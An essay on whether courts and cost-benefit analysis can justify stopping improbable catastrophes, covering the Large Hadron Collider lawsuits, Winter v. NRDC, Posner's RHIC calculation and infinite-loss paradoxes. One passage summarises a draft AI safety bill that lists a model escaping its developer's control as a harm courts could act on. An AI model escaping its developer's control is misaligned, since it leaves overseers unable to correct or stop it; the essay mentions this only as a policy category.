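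American courts seldom stop a careless activity before it causes harm, partly because negligence requires an injury. Someone can drive carelessly all day and owe nobody anything if she hurts nobody, and a judge who stopped her in the morning would never learn whether she was going to hit someone. People also rarely have occasion to ask a court for such an order. Most don't know who is going to injure them, and those who do can usually turn to the police or a regulator. Johnson gives the example of a neighbor who gets drunk and fires guns in his front yard while children play next door. The neighbor is certainly negligent, but calling the police is quicker than suing.

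Johnson did find some cases in which people asked courts to stop an activity they considered dangerous. A New Jersey court recognized a telephone company employee's right to a workplace free of her colleagues' tobacco smoke. In 1892 a New York court refused to stop the blasting of bedrock that had already damaged a neighbor's property, but it invited the neighbor to come back if he gathered more evidence of danger. A federal court in New York wrote that judges may stop life-threatening activities before anyone is hurt. It refused the injunction, however, because the plaintiffs, patients at a psychiatric hospital, had not proved that a homeless shelter next door would endanger them. Johnson's main text counts that injunction as granted, although his footnote records the refusal.

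The case closest to a catastrophe suit is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), which the Sixth Circuit decided a year before *Carroll Towing*. A coal company in the mountains of eastern Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine. The railroad feared that the ground above would slide onto its track and asked for an injunction. Each side called the same number of experts, and they contradicted each other. The trial judge found that the ground would probably slip, though not necessarily onto the railroad's property. An injunction would greatly harm the coal company, while money could pay for any damaged track. A slide would kill people only if it coincided with a passing train, which he thought too unlikely to count.

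The Sixth Circuit reversed his decision. It accepted that the line was not busy and that a disaster was unlikely, but held that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds," because no remedy is adequate for a death. Johnson thinks these words fit the collider case particularly well, and the ruling is a precedent a plaintiff can cite for an injunction against a danger that will probably never cause harm.

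The words "at whatever odds" fit badly with Hand's formula, though, because they leave out probability. Taken literally, the sentence would also forbid the railroad to run trains, since trains sometimes kill people. The result is easier to defend on its facts, because the ground was likely to move, trains ran underneath it, and an accident involving a loaded passenger train would be a large loss (L). A court that multiplied the probability by the loss might well have reached the same decision, but it would not follow that a one-in-a-billion danger also warrants an injunction.

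### Must the harm be likely?

The Supreme Court has since moved in nearly the opposite direction. For forty years the US Navy had used sonar in training exercises off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The lower courts restricted the exercises while the suit was pending. The Navy accepted four of the restrictions and challenged two, one of which required it to shut down the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

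In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors her, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit had required a plaintiff with a strong case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which Roberts called too lenient. He found that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the plaintiffs, and added that a permanent injunction of the same kind would be wrong for the same reason.

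Roberts's test requires a minimum probability of harm, while in Posner's formula a large enough loss can offset any probability, however small. A one-in-a-million danger is not likely in any ordinary sense, so a suit over it would seem to fail before the judge reached the balance of hardships. If the plaintiffs in the earlier example of the $30 quadrillion experiment had a 90% chance of winning, the expected cost would be $27 billion for refusing the order and $100 million for granting it. On a literal reading of *Winter*, the court would still have to refuse.

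A plaintiff could point out that Roberts did not strictly need the requirement of likely harm, because the Navy would have won on the balance of hardships anyway. He also thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment," which suggests that he might have looked differently at a novel experiment. But he was explaining the purpose of NEPA, which is to produce information about effects that nobody has studied, and he did not say that a new activity would excuse a plaintiff from showing that harm was likely. A plaintiff might also argue that exposure to the danger is itself a certain harm. However, that argument would allow every risk, however small, to meet the requirement, and courts have shown little sympathy for suits based on fear alone.

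Justice Ginsburg gave a better reply in her dissent, writing that courts had always used a sliding scale, sometimes accepting "a lower likelihood of harm when the likelihood of success is very high," and that she did not believe the majority had rejected it. Brown and Fazio (2010), two lawyers who bring environmental cases, went further and argued from dictionary definitions that "likely" and "possible" mean much the same. That is hard to reconcile with the majority opinion, which accepts "likely" and rejects "possible." Their stronger point is that the Ninth Circuit had in practice granted these orders only when harm was imminent and more than speculative, so the new wording changed few results in ordinary environmental cases. It would change more in a case where everyone agrees that the harm is improbable.

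Lower courts also had to decide what *Winter* meant for the "serious questions" test. Under this older alternative, a plaintiff who was not likely to win could still get an injunction if her claim raised serious questions and the hardships tipped sharply in her favor. Brown and Fazio report that, of 60 trial court decisions in the Ninth Circuit between March and October 2009, about 80% still used the sliding scale, alone or in combination with *Winter*, and 14% used only the *Winter* test. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that the serious questions test survived, and in January 2011 it declined to reconsider. The Second and Seventh Circuits also kept a sliding scale, while the Fourth Circuit gave it up. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court required the four-part *Winter* test for injunctions sought by the federal labor board, but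 it did not settle the disagreement between the circuits.

The surviving version helps plaintiffs less than its name suggests. Under *Cottrell*, a plaintiff can raise serious questions instead of showing a likelihood of winning, but must still show that irreparable harm is likely. In the combined formula, this means the Ninth Circuit will accept a lower W if the hardships are lopsided enough, but not a low P. A plaintiff trying to prevent a very improbable disaster needs the court to accept a low P more than a lower W.

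### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, under the border between France and Switzerland, smashes beams of subatomic particles together at very high energies. It belongs to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. In March 2008, before CERN switched it on, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop it. They alleged that it might destroy the Earth by producing a small black hole, by starting a reaction that turned the planet into a "strangelet" (a lump of exotic matter), or by forming a magnetic monopole that set off another runaway reaction. CERN's safety group had concluded there was no basis for concern.

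The plaintiffs needed an American law that the collider might be breaking, and they chose NEPA. The US government had helped pay for the machine without preparing an environmental impact statement. The plaintiffs sued the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the American laboratory Fermilab. They also named CERN, although *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (Cuniberti, 2008) reports that one of them told the *New York Times* he didn't know whether CERN would show up. Johnson notes that even if they had won, NEPA would have required only a pause while someone wrote the statement.

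In September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. NEPA applies only to "major Federal actions," so she considered how much the U.S. government had paid and how much control it had. It had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and courts in earlier cases had found shares of 10% and 6% too small. It had helped build 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets and was a non-voting observer on CERN's governing council. Gillmor therefore held that the collider was not a major federal action and that the court had no jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists," but that it belonged in politics.

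The ruling rested on a narrow ground. The plaintiffs had relied on a single federal statute and argued no other basis for federal jurisdiction, and the ruling left open whether an American state court could have heard the case. Cuniberti, who writes on conflicts between legal systems, was disappointed that Gillmor had not needed to say which country's courts may hear a case about the end of the world.

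Wagner appealed, and by the time the court ruled, the collider had been running for months at half its full energy. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) is a short unpublished decision that sets no precedent, but it came closer to the question of risk. The three judges held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because standing requires a credible threat of harm and he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences." They added that the missing impact statement would not cause the Earth's destruction, and that an order against the US government would not stop a machine that CERN controlled. Nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, reported that Wagner planned to seek a review.

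The ruling on standing matters for any suit over an improbable disaster because, like *Winter*, it requires a minimum likelihood of harm, however large the loss would be. Courts would apparently treat a one-in-a-million chance of losing a barn the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing the planet, although Hand's formula would justify far greater precautions against the second. Courts have a practical reason for such a rule, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe and make the loss as large as they like. The rule keeps out suits over imagined catastrophes, but it may also keep out a suit in which the small probability is real.

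European courts were no more receptive. CERN's treaties with France and Switzerland give it immunity from legal process in both countries. The treaties require CERN to provide a way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration. Johnson found no sign that any opponent had asked for this, and CERN would have controlled its form. In June 2008 a woman filed a complaint in Zurich about the danger to her life. She also sued in Germany and appealed up to the Federal Constitutional Court, which refused to hear the case in 2010. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a brief email that gave no reasons.

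Johnson thinks a better-planned American suit could at least have brought CERN into court. CERN's immunity does not extend to the United States, and it did enough business there to be sued. To save money, it had arranged for computers around the world to process the collider's data, and Fermilab, near Chicago, was to handle an eighth of the full flow. In his view, that would easily have given an Illinois court jurisdiction.

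Johnson then imagines a judge deciding on a preliminary injunction under the serious questions test. An injunction would idle thousands of workers and delay discoveries about the basic structure of the universe, possibly for years. If the judge refused and the plaintiffs were right, a black hole would consume the Earth. Johnson concludes that the hardships tip far more than "sharply" in the plaintiffs' favor. The case then depends on whether their questions are serious. A judge can hardly work that out alone because the physics is too difficult, and every expert has a personal stake, either in a career or in the planet's survival.

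This argument is weak because it compares the two hardships without discounting them for probability. Johnson anticipates the objection that the judge should discount the destruction of the Earth by its improbability, and he replies that the harm is so great that it tends to swamp even a tremendous discount. It did not do so in the table above, where a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $30 quadrillion came to an expected loss of only $30 million. Whether the discount is large enough depends on the actual probability and the price given to extinction. Johnson also uses a version of the test from cases decided before *Winter*. Under *Cottrell*, his judge would have to find that the black hole was likely, and no plaintiff had much hope of proving that.

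### A proposed test for dangerous AI models

Johnson says that an injunction would be easy to get if a worldwide accelerator agency had set binding safety standards and the collider violated one. The plaintiffs would not need to rely on negligence or stretch an environmental law. Legislators could set similar standards for other dangers, and they would have to choose how probable the harm must be before a court may act.

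A recent example is a draft AI safety bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in the US Congress and that *Politico* published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The government could block the release or use of an AI model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

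This would remove some of the obstacles that stopped Wagner. The law would name who may sue and what they must show, and the developers would be within reach of an American court. But the draft handles probability much as *Winter* does. It sets one minimum for the size of the harm and another for how imminent it is, and exceeding one does not make up for falling short of the other. A model about to cause $2 billion of damage could meet the test, while one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone might not, even though valuing that loss at $30 quadrillion gives an expected loss of $30 billion, fifteen times as large. Much would depend on whether judges read "imminent" as referring to how soon the harm would come, how probable it is, or both.

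*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who called the proposals "sensible policies." Safety advocates objected strongly. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and that it arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Anthropic then told lawmakers that it would rewrite the wording on which state laws the bill would override, which it called "not precise enough." The announced change did not cover the requirement that the government prove an imminent risk in court.

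## What did the calculation show for particle colliders?

Four years before the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, Posner put figures on the danger from an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island built to smash gold nuclei together. The physicist Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, traces the scare to an article about RHIC in *Scientific American* in March 1999. Some readers wrote in alarm, including Walter Wagner, who asked about black holes and later sued over the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were out of the question, but that the machine might conceivably produce strangelets, which he thought harmless. By July the *Sunday Times* of London reported that the collider could destroy the Earth.

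Strangelets, the lumps of exotic matter in Wagner's later lawsuit, would contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, described how one might consume the planet. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. It might then become negative again and attract another. Once it reached about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would sink to the center of the Earth, where it could keep growing until it had turned the whole planet into a ball about 100 meters in radius.

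Brookhaven's director asked Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists to assess the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions that would have to hold for a disaster: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, a collision can make such a lump, and the lump is negatively charged. The physicists considered each condition unlikely and pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. They saw no reason to delay the collider, which began running in 2000, but they declined to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity.

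### Posner's calculation

Posner did this calculation in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and repeated much of it in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He compared the benefits and costs of RHIC over its planned ten years, discounting those in later years at 3% a year because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today.

| | Posner's figure | Present value over ten years |
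|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the research | $250 million a year | $2.1 billion |
| Cost of building and running RHIC | $600 million, then $130 million a year | –$1.7 billion |
| Expected loss from extinction | 1 in 10 million a year × $600 trillion | –$0.5 billion |
| Net result | | –$0.1 billion |

Johnson sets out the third line slightly differently. A yearly probability of one in 10 million adds up to one in a million over ten years, and discounting reduces the $600 trillion to about $500 trillion. Multiplying the two again gives $500 million.

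In the Hand formula, the precaution is to do without the collider, so B is the $400 million by which the benefits exceed the costs. Because PL is larger, at $500 million, the collider should not go ahead.

Posner called the benefit figure a "wild guess" and thought it far too high. He doubted that taxpayers should pay to satisfy physicists' curiosity about the early history of the universe, which RHIC was built to study. He also called his price for extinction extremely conservative. Both choices favor the collider, so a result against it should be more convincing.

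However, Posner's choice of probability weakens the calculation. The two groups of physicists had published upper limits on the risk, which come to one in 500 million a year for Dar and colleagues and one in 5 million a year for one of the Brookhaven panel's cases. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a long review of the book, that Posner picked a number between them. His figure, one in 10 million a year, is almost exactly their average. Posner admitted that it was a guess, but averaging two upper limits does not produce an estimate, and the true probability could be far below both.

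The calculation also includes $600 million in construction costs that had already been spent. Brookhaven finished building RHIC in 1999, the year the public began to worry about it, and it had been running for four years when Posner's book came out. Switching it off would have given up $250 million of benefits a year and saved $130 million of running costs, so B was $120 million a year. The expected loss was $60 million a year, so by Posner's figures RHIC was worth running once it existed, even though building it was a mistake.

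### The price of extinction

Posner bases his price for extinction on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $500 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death that year. Together they receive an extra $5 million, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. Studies of actual wages give figures of about that size. Sunstein reports in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that the US Environmental Protection Agency used $6.1 million.

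Posner valued each life at $50,000. For six billion people, this comes to $300 trillion, which he doubled as a "crude adjustment" for people who would never be born.

Posner chose the lower figure because the price people put on a risk is not proportional to its probability. A worker who accepts $500 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death would not accept $2.5 million for a one-in-two risk, and might refuse any sum. Posner supposed that the price also falls disproportionately for tiny risks, which people hardly bother to avoid. Someone who values her life at $5 million would pay 50 cents to remove a one-in-10-million risk of death, but only half a cent if she valued it at $50,000.

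Johnson objects that a death is an equally great loss however improbable it was ("Dead is dead"). In his example, a peach has one chance in a billion of carrying a lethal strain of *E. coli*, and a person it kills is as dead as if the chance had been one in three. Johnson accepts that people may demand disproportionately little compensation for bearing a tiny risk, but he considers this irrational. He thinks cost-benefit analysis is useful partly because it keeps such irrationality out of decisions.

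Posner has a good reply to the peach. The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, not the price of a death, since hardly anyone would agree to be killed for $5 million. Before the collider runs, people can buy only a small change in risk. If they would rather keep their 50 cents, a government that spends it for them buys them something they value less than the money. Johnson's preferred figure of $5 million comes from the same kind of evidence, gathered at somewhat higher risks.

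This defense depends on people really caring a hundred times less about each unit of a very small risk, and Parson finds none of Posner's evidence for that persuasive. Wage studies do not cover risks below one in a million, and hardly could, because the extra pay would be a few dollars at most. People ignore some tiny risks but exaggerate others, especially those they find unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreadful, and a strangelet would seem to be all three. Parson also questions the analogy with large risks, because the usual theory of why people demand so much money to face likely death also implies a constant price per unit of risk below about one in 1,000.

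The lower price also leads to contradictions. A thousand separate dangers of one in 10 million add up to about one in 10,000. Avoiding them all is worth $500 if they are priced together at $5 million a life, but $5 in total if each is priced separately at $50,000 a life. Posner applied the reduction to probabilities below one in a million, so it covers RHIC's yearly risk but not its risk over ten years, which is exactly one in a million. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Posner himself suggests adding up risks over a century to make distant dangers clearer.

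Posner's asteroid figures have an even odder result. For a strike that would kill 1.5 billion people, with an annual probability above one in a million, he valued each life at $2 million, for a total loss of $3 quadrillion. For a much rarer strike that would kill everyone, he valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. He thus valued the loss of a quarter of humanity at five times the loss of all of it. Posner lowered L because P was small, so the same improbability reduced the expected loss twice. Johnson therefore seems right to reject the $50,000 figure, although the peach example alone does not prove it.

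Posner could still say that he meant $50,000 a life only as a minimum. If the collider fails the test at that value, it fails by far more at $5 million. Parson grants this. But the collider failed by only $100 million, and small changes to the other figures would reverse the result.

### Changing the figures

Johnson showed how easily different assumptions can favor the collider. He raised the benefits to $350 million a year, arguing that a single good patent can be worth billions, and lowered the value of a life to $35,000. This made the total benefits $3.0 billion and the loss from extinction $180 trillion, for a net gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have forgotten to double the loss to account for future lives, as Posner did. With the doubling, the loss is about $360 trillion and the net gain is about $0.9 billion, so the collider still comes out ahead.

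Nearly all of the change comes from the benefits. Raising them to $350 million while keeping Posner's price for extinction gives a gain of $0.8 billion. Conversely, Parson points out that if the benefits are $200 million a year, RHIC is not worth building even if it is perfectly safe. If the risk is one in 500 million a year, as the limit from Dar and colleagues would allow, the expected loss falls from $500 million to about $10 million.

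Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, compared Posner's method with a satirist's argument that the Earth should blow up the moon before the moon's inhabitants attack. The satirist multiplied a minute probability by a vast loss and found that the result exceeded the cost of using up the world's nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair to the extent that anyone can invent both numbers, though Posner at least started from published limits.

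Johnson next set the value of a life back to $5 million. The loss of six billion lives would then come to $30 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. At Posner's probability of one in a million over ten years, the expected loss is $30 billion, far more than anyone had suggested RHIC's research was worth.

To include future generations, Johnson valued a year of one person's life at $129,000, a figure from research on the cost-effectiveness of kidney dialysis. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly five billion years. For a constant population of six billion, the loss over that time would be $3.87 septillion, or $3,870,000,000,000,000,000,000,000.

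This last figure is so large because Johnson did not discount it. The lost years are worth $774 trillion annually. At Posner's rate of 3%, losing that much every year forever has a present value of only about $26 quadrillion, slightly less than the figure for people now alive. Posner's chapter explains that a 3% rate gives the same total as counting the next 33 years in full and ignoring everything afterward. Someone who thinks that a life in the year 3000 matters as much as a life today would reject that, and would be left with a figure roughly in the septillions of dollars.

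Johnson then argued that the loss might be zero. Under American common law, the estate of a person killed by negligence recovers no damages for the death itself. Statutes may let relatives sue, and the estate may claim for any suffering before death. If a collider killed everyone instantly, there would be no suffering to claim for and no relatives left to sue. But these rules concern who collects money after a death. In the *Harris Stanley* mining case, the Sixth Circuit treated the lack of an adequate remedy for death as a reason to prevent it, not as evidence that death is no loss.

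Because these prices differ so much, it is useful to calculate the break-even probability, above which the expected loss from a disaster would exceed the collider's net benefit of $400 million. It equals that benefit divided by the loss if the disaster happened.

| Price of extinction | Break-even probability over ten years | Expected loss at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 trillion (Posner, discounted) | 8 in 10 million | $500 million |
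| $30 quadrillion | 1.3 in 100 million | $30 billion |
| $3.87 septillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion (10 to the 16th) | $3.87 quintillion |

For a collider already built, the break-even probabilities are about two and a half times as high, because construction costs are no longer deducted from B. At Posner's price, his guess of one in a million is just above the break-even point for building RHIC, and the ten-year limit from Dar and colleagues, 2 in 100 million, is one-fortieth of it. At $30 quadrillion, the same limit is slightly above the break-even point. At $3.87 septillion, even the strictest of the Brookhaven panel's limits, 2 in 100 billion, is about 200,000 times the break-even point. If the loss is infinite, the break-even probability is zero.

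### What an upper limit allows

Dar and colleagues derived their limit from exploding stars. If heavy nuclei colliding in space produced dangerous strangelets, some would drift into the gas that forms new stars and later destroy those stars. Astronomers would see the explosions as extra supernovae, but a typical galaxy has only a few supernovae in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

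Kent (2003), a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this was wrong. The limit is one in 500 million per year, so over 500 million years the permitted risk adds up to a high probability of destroying the Earth. Kent then considered the planned ten years, over which the limit comes to 2 in 100 million. Multiplied by six billion people, that is an expected 120 deaths. The weakest of the Brookhaven panel's limits, one in 100,000, allows an expected 60,000 deaths.

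Kent asked whether the government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He thought it clearly would not, and guessed that most people would tolerate fewer than ten deaths, if any. He then argued that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. This assumes both that society should not prefer a gamble to a certain loss of the same expected size, and that killing six billion people is at least six billion times as bad as killing one. Posner's reduced price for a life contradicts the second assumption. At $5 million a life, 120 deaths cost $600 million, more than RHIC's net benefit of $400 million.

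The figure of 120 is the most that the limit allows, not a forecast. Kent wrote that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He disputed only the suggestion that the limits from astronomy were reassuring by themselves, not the theoretical case for RHIC's safety. His argument against that suggestion is sound, but it does not support treating an upper limit as the actual probability in a cost-benefit calculation, as Posner in effect did.

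Kent also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which he read as forbidding more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. To keep expected deaths equally low when everyone is at risk, the probability of a catastrophe would have to be well below one in a quadrillion per year. If the Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, counting those future lives would lower the limit to one in 10 billion trillion. Kent considered the second figure much more controversial because people disagree about whether the absence of future generations is a loss to anyone.

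The physicist Álvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent reports no reason for this, and any plausible reason would seem to rule out ordinary safety analysis too. The first version of the Brookhaven panel's report had described a limit of roughly one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent's criticism, the panel removed that language, declined to say what risk was acceptable, and relied on theory instead. It wrote that several independent theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Kent accepted this as a scientific response, but he understood that the government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again.

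Kapusta, replying to Posner, contrasted the collider with a lottery. If the odds of winning a lottery are one in 5 million, someone eventually wins, but RHIC might run forever without harm, because the probability of disaster reflects doubt about whether the laws of nature permit one at all. That is a good reason not to expect accidents at a regular rate, but it doesn't change the expected loss from switching the machine on, since a person who does not know which laws hold faces the same gamble either way.

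Some people at CERN and Brookhaven proposed an "asteroid test," under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by noting that far more people die of natural causes. He was more sympathetic to the complaint that he had ignored the benefits of research, which might one day save many lives. But those benefits would be a reason to take the risk, whereas the physicists had presented it as negligible.

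### Working back from what people spend

For many catastrophes, there isn't even an upper limit on the probability. Posner therefore proposed inverse cost-benefit analysis, which divides what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability at which that spending would equal the expected loss. If the disaster seems much more likely than that, the government is probably spending too little.

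Posner's example was a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the deaths would cost $700 trillion, which he rounded up to $1 quadrillion to cover the wider damage. The federal government was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives one in 500,000, and Posner thought the real yearly probability was higher.

Posner applied the same method to asteroids. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on them, against a possible loss of $3 quadrillion from a strike that would kill 1.5 billion people. That spending implies a probability of one in 750 million, but astronomers estimated about one in 250,000, some 3,000 times higher. RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), an account of a talk Posner gave at a research institute in Washington, quotes him as saying that such dangers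 are neglected because they are "too weird for most people to take seriously."

Parson's main objection is that the method compares totals instead of calculating, as in the workshop example, what the next dollar achieves. Posner knew this, and noted that $2 billion might already have cut the chance of the biological attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The remaining expected loss would be $100 billion, but there might be no further precautions worth buying.

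Parson shows when the shortcut works. Suppose that the probability P falls as spending E rises, according to P = k/Eᵃ, where k is a constant and a measures how well spending works. If the catastrophe would cause a loss L, the sum of spending and expected loss is lowest when E/L = a × P. At that point, Posner's ratio, E/L, equals the probability only if a is 1, meaning that doubling the spending halves the risk. If a is 0.1, doubling the spending reduces the risk by only about 7%, and the best budget is a tenth of the remaining expected loss. A government with that budget would look negligent by Posner's method although it was spending the right amount. A tenfold error matters little for the asteroids, where the gap was 3,000-fold and better telescopes were an obvious purchase.

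The method is much less useful for strangelets. Posner said nobody was spending anything to reduce the risk, which would imply a probability of zero. Parson thought it fairer to count the cost of the safety studies, and $1 million a year implies a probability of one in 600 million. But he saw no evident way to limit the danger except to close the collider or restrict the research, so neither number helps much. He credited Posner with making people ask what such machines are worth to the public, but he expected the decision to depend on how people weigh caution against the pursuit of knowledge, and any figures to be added afterward to justify it.

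Kent saw an option between closing RHIC and running it as planned. Physicists could have done more theoretical work, and perhaps cautious preliminary experiments, before starting the full program. On Posner's figures, postponing about $1 billion of net benefits for a year at a 3% discount rate would have cost about $30 million, not counting idle staff. The expected loss was $500 million. Under the Hand formula, a year's delay would have been worth its cost if it had more than about a 6% chance of revealing a real danger in time to stop.

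## What happens when the loss is infinite or has no upper limit?

Posner values extinction at $600 trillion and Johnson at $3.87 septillion, but both figures are finite, so under the Hand formula a small enough probability makes PL less than the cost of a precaution. If extinction is an infinite loss, PL exceeds any finite cost at every probability above zero. The expected loss can also be infinite when every possible loss is finite, which is a separate problem and needs a different remedy. This happens if a worse outcome is always possible and losses grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink.

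### Johnson's infinite loss

Johnson tried an infinite loss before he tried Posner's figures. He reasoned that the Earth and everything on it are the sum of all value for humanity, so no price could make their loss acceptable. For the probability, he used a 2008 safety study by the physicists Giddings and Mangano, who had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. He then calculated the price of the risk, R = PL, for two readings of that phrase:

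- If P is zero, R = 0 × ∞ = 0, and there is no reason to stop the collider.
- If P is one in a trillion, R = ∞, and no benefit could justify running it.

Both numbers are fair readings of the physicists' words. The infinite loss causes the problem. If the loss were $30 quadrillion, the expected loss would be zero under one reading and $30,000 under the other, and a judge could ignore the difference.

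The first result also depends on a convention, since ordinary arithmetic does not define zero times infinity. For example, if the probability is 1/n and the loss is n, their product stays at 1 however large n becomes, but if the loss is n², the product grows without limit. Mathematicians who work with expected values define zero times infinity as zero, so that impossible outcomes add nothing to the average. This is sensible, but it applies only to outcomes that cannot happen, and does not justify rounding a probability of one in a trillion down to zero.

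Johnson's premise doesn't establish that the loss is infinite. Most people wouldn't agree to be killed on the spot for any sum of money, yet they cross busy roads to save a few minutes. They would not do so if death were infinitely worse than a short delay.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the formula gives no answer when the precaution also carries some chance of extinction. In a footnote, Johnson quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that the collider was "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out." If there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that Hawking was right, closing the collider has an infinite expected loss too. The burden of closing it (B) and the expected loss from running it (PL) are then both infinite, so neither is less than the other. This would be true even if running the collider had a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity and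 closing it had a one-in-a-trillion chance.

### Pascal's wager

The same problem arises in Pascal's wager. In the *Pensées* (1670), Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God requires giving up only something finite and offers a chance of infinite happiness, so a reasonable person should wager that God exists. Alan Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) develops an objection that Antony Duff raised earlier. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so her expected happiness is as great as that of someone who wagers outright. The same is true of someone who will wager only if she wins a lottery. Pascal's calculation therefore gives no reason to prefer the outright wager.

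If a loss is infinite, the same arithmetic makes partial precautions look worthless. A safeguard that cuts the chance of extinction from one in ten to one in a trillion still leaves the expected loss infinite.

The usual solution is to compare the probabilities. The philosopher George Schlesinger suggested that when several options have infinite expected value, a person should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. For losses, the equivalent rule is to choose the option least likely to bring the infinite loss. The strict reading of P, as the reduction in the chance of harm, already has this effect. If a precaution makes extinction less likely on balance, PL is infinite and the precaution is required, but a precaution that makes extinction more likely is forbidden.

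Under this repair, finite stakes count only when the probabilities of extinction are exactly equal, which they almost never are. Suppose one policy would certainly kill a billion people and leave a 1% chance of extinction, while another would kill nobody and leave a 1.000001% chance. The rule requires choosing the first. A court deciding whether a café needs a guard rail would also have to ask whether making the rail would slightly change the probability of extinction. Nobody could estimate such a change, but under the rule it would outweigh any number of injuries the rail would prevent.

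### Finite losses with an infinite average

Suppose that a danger causes a loss of $2 million with probability 1/2, $4 million with probability 1/4, $8 million with probability 1/8, and so on, so that the nth outcome is a loss of 2ⁿ million dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each outcome adds $1 million, its loss times its probability, to the expected loss. If the list stops after N outcomes, the expected loss is N million dollars, and if it never stops, the expected loss is infinite. This is the St. Petersburg paradox with losses in place of winnings. The original, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, is a puzzle about a coin-tossing game.

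A precaution that removed this danger for $25 million would fail the Hand test if the list stopped after 20 outcomes, when the largest possible loss is about $1 trillion, but would pass if it stopped after 30, when the largest is about $1 quadrillion. The ten additional outcomes have a combined probability of about one in a million, so accident records would be unlikely to show whether they belong on the list.

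The effect of the stopping point depends on how quickly the losses grow. In every case in this table, the probability halves from one outcome to the next, and only the growth of the losses differs.

| Outcomes counted | Expected loss if losses grow 1.5 times at each step | If they double | If they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.8 million | $10 million | $2 billion |
| 20 | $3.0 million | $20 million | $2.1 trillion |
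| 30 | $3.0 million | $30 million | $2.1 quadrillion |
| No limit | $3 million | Infinite | Infinite |

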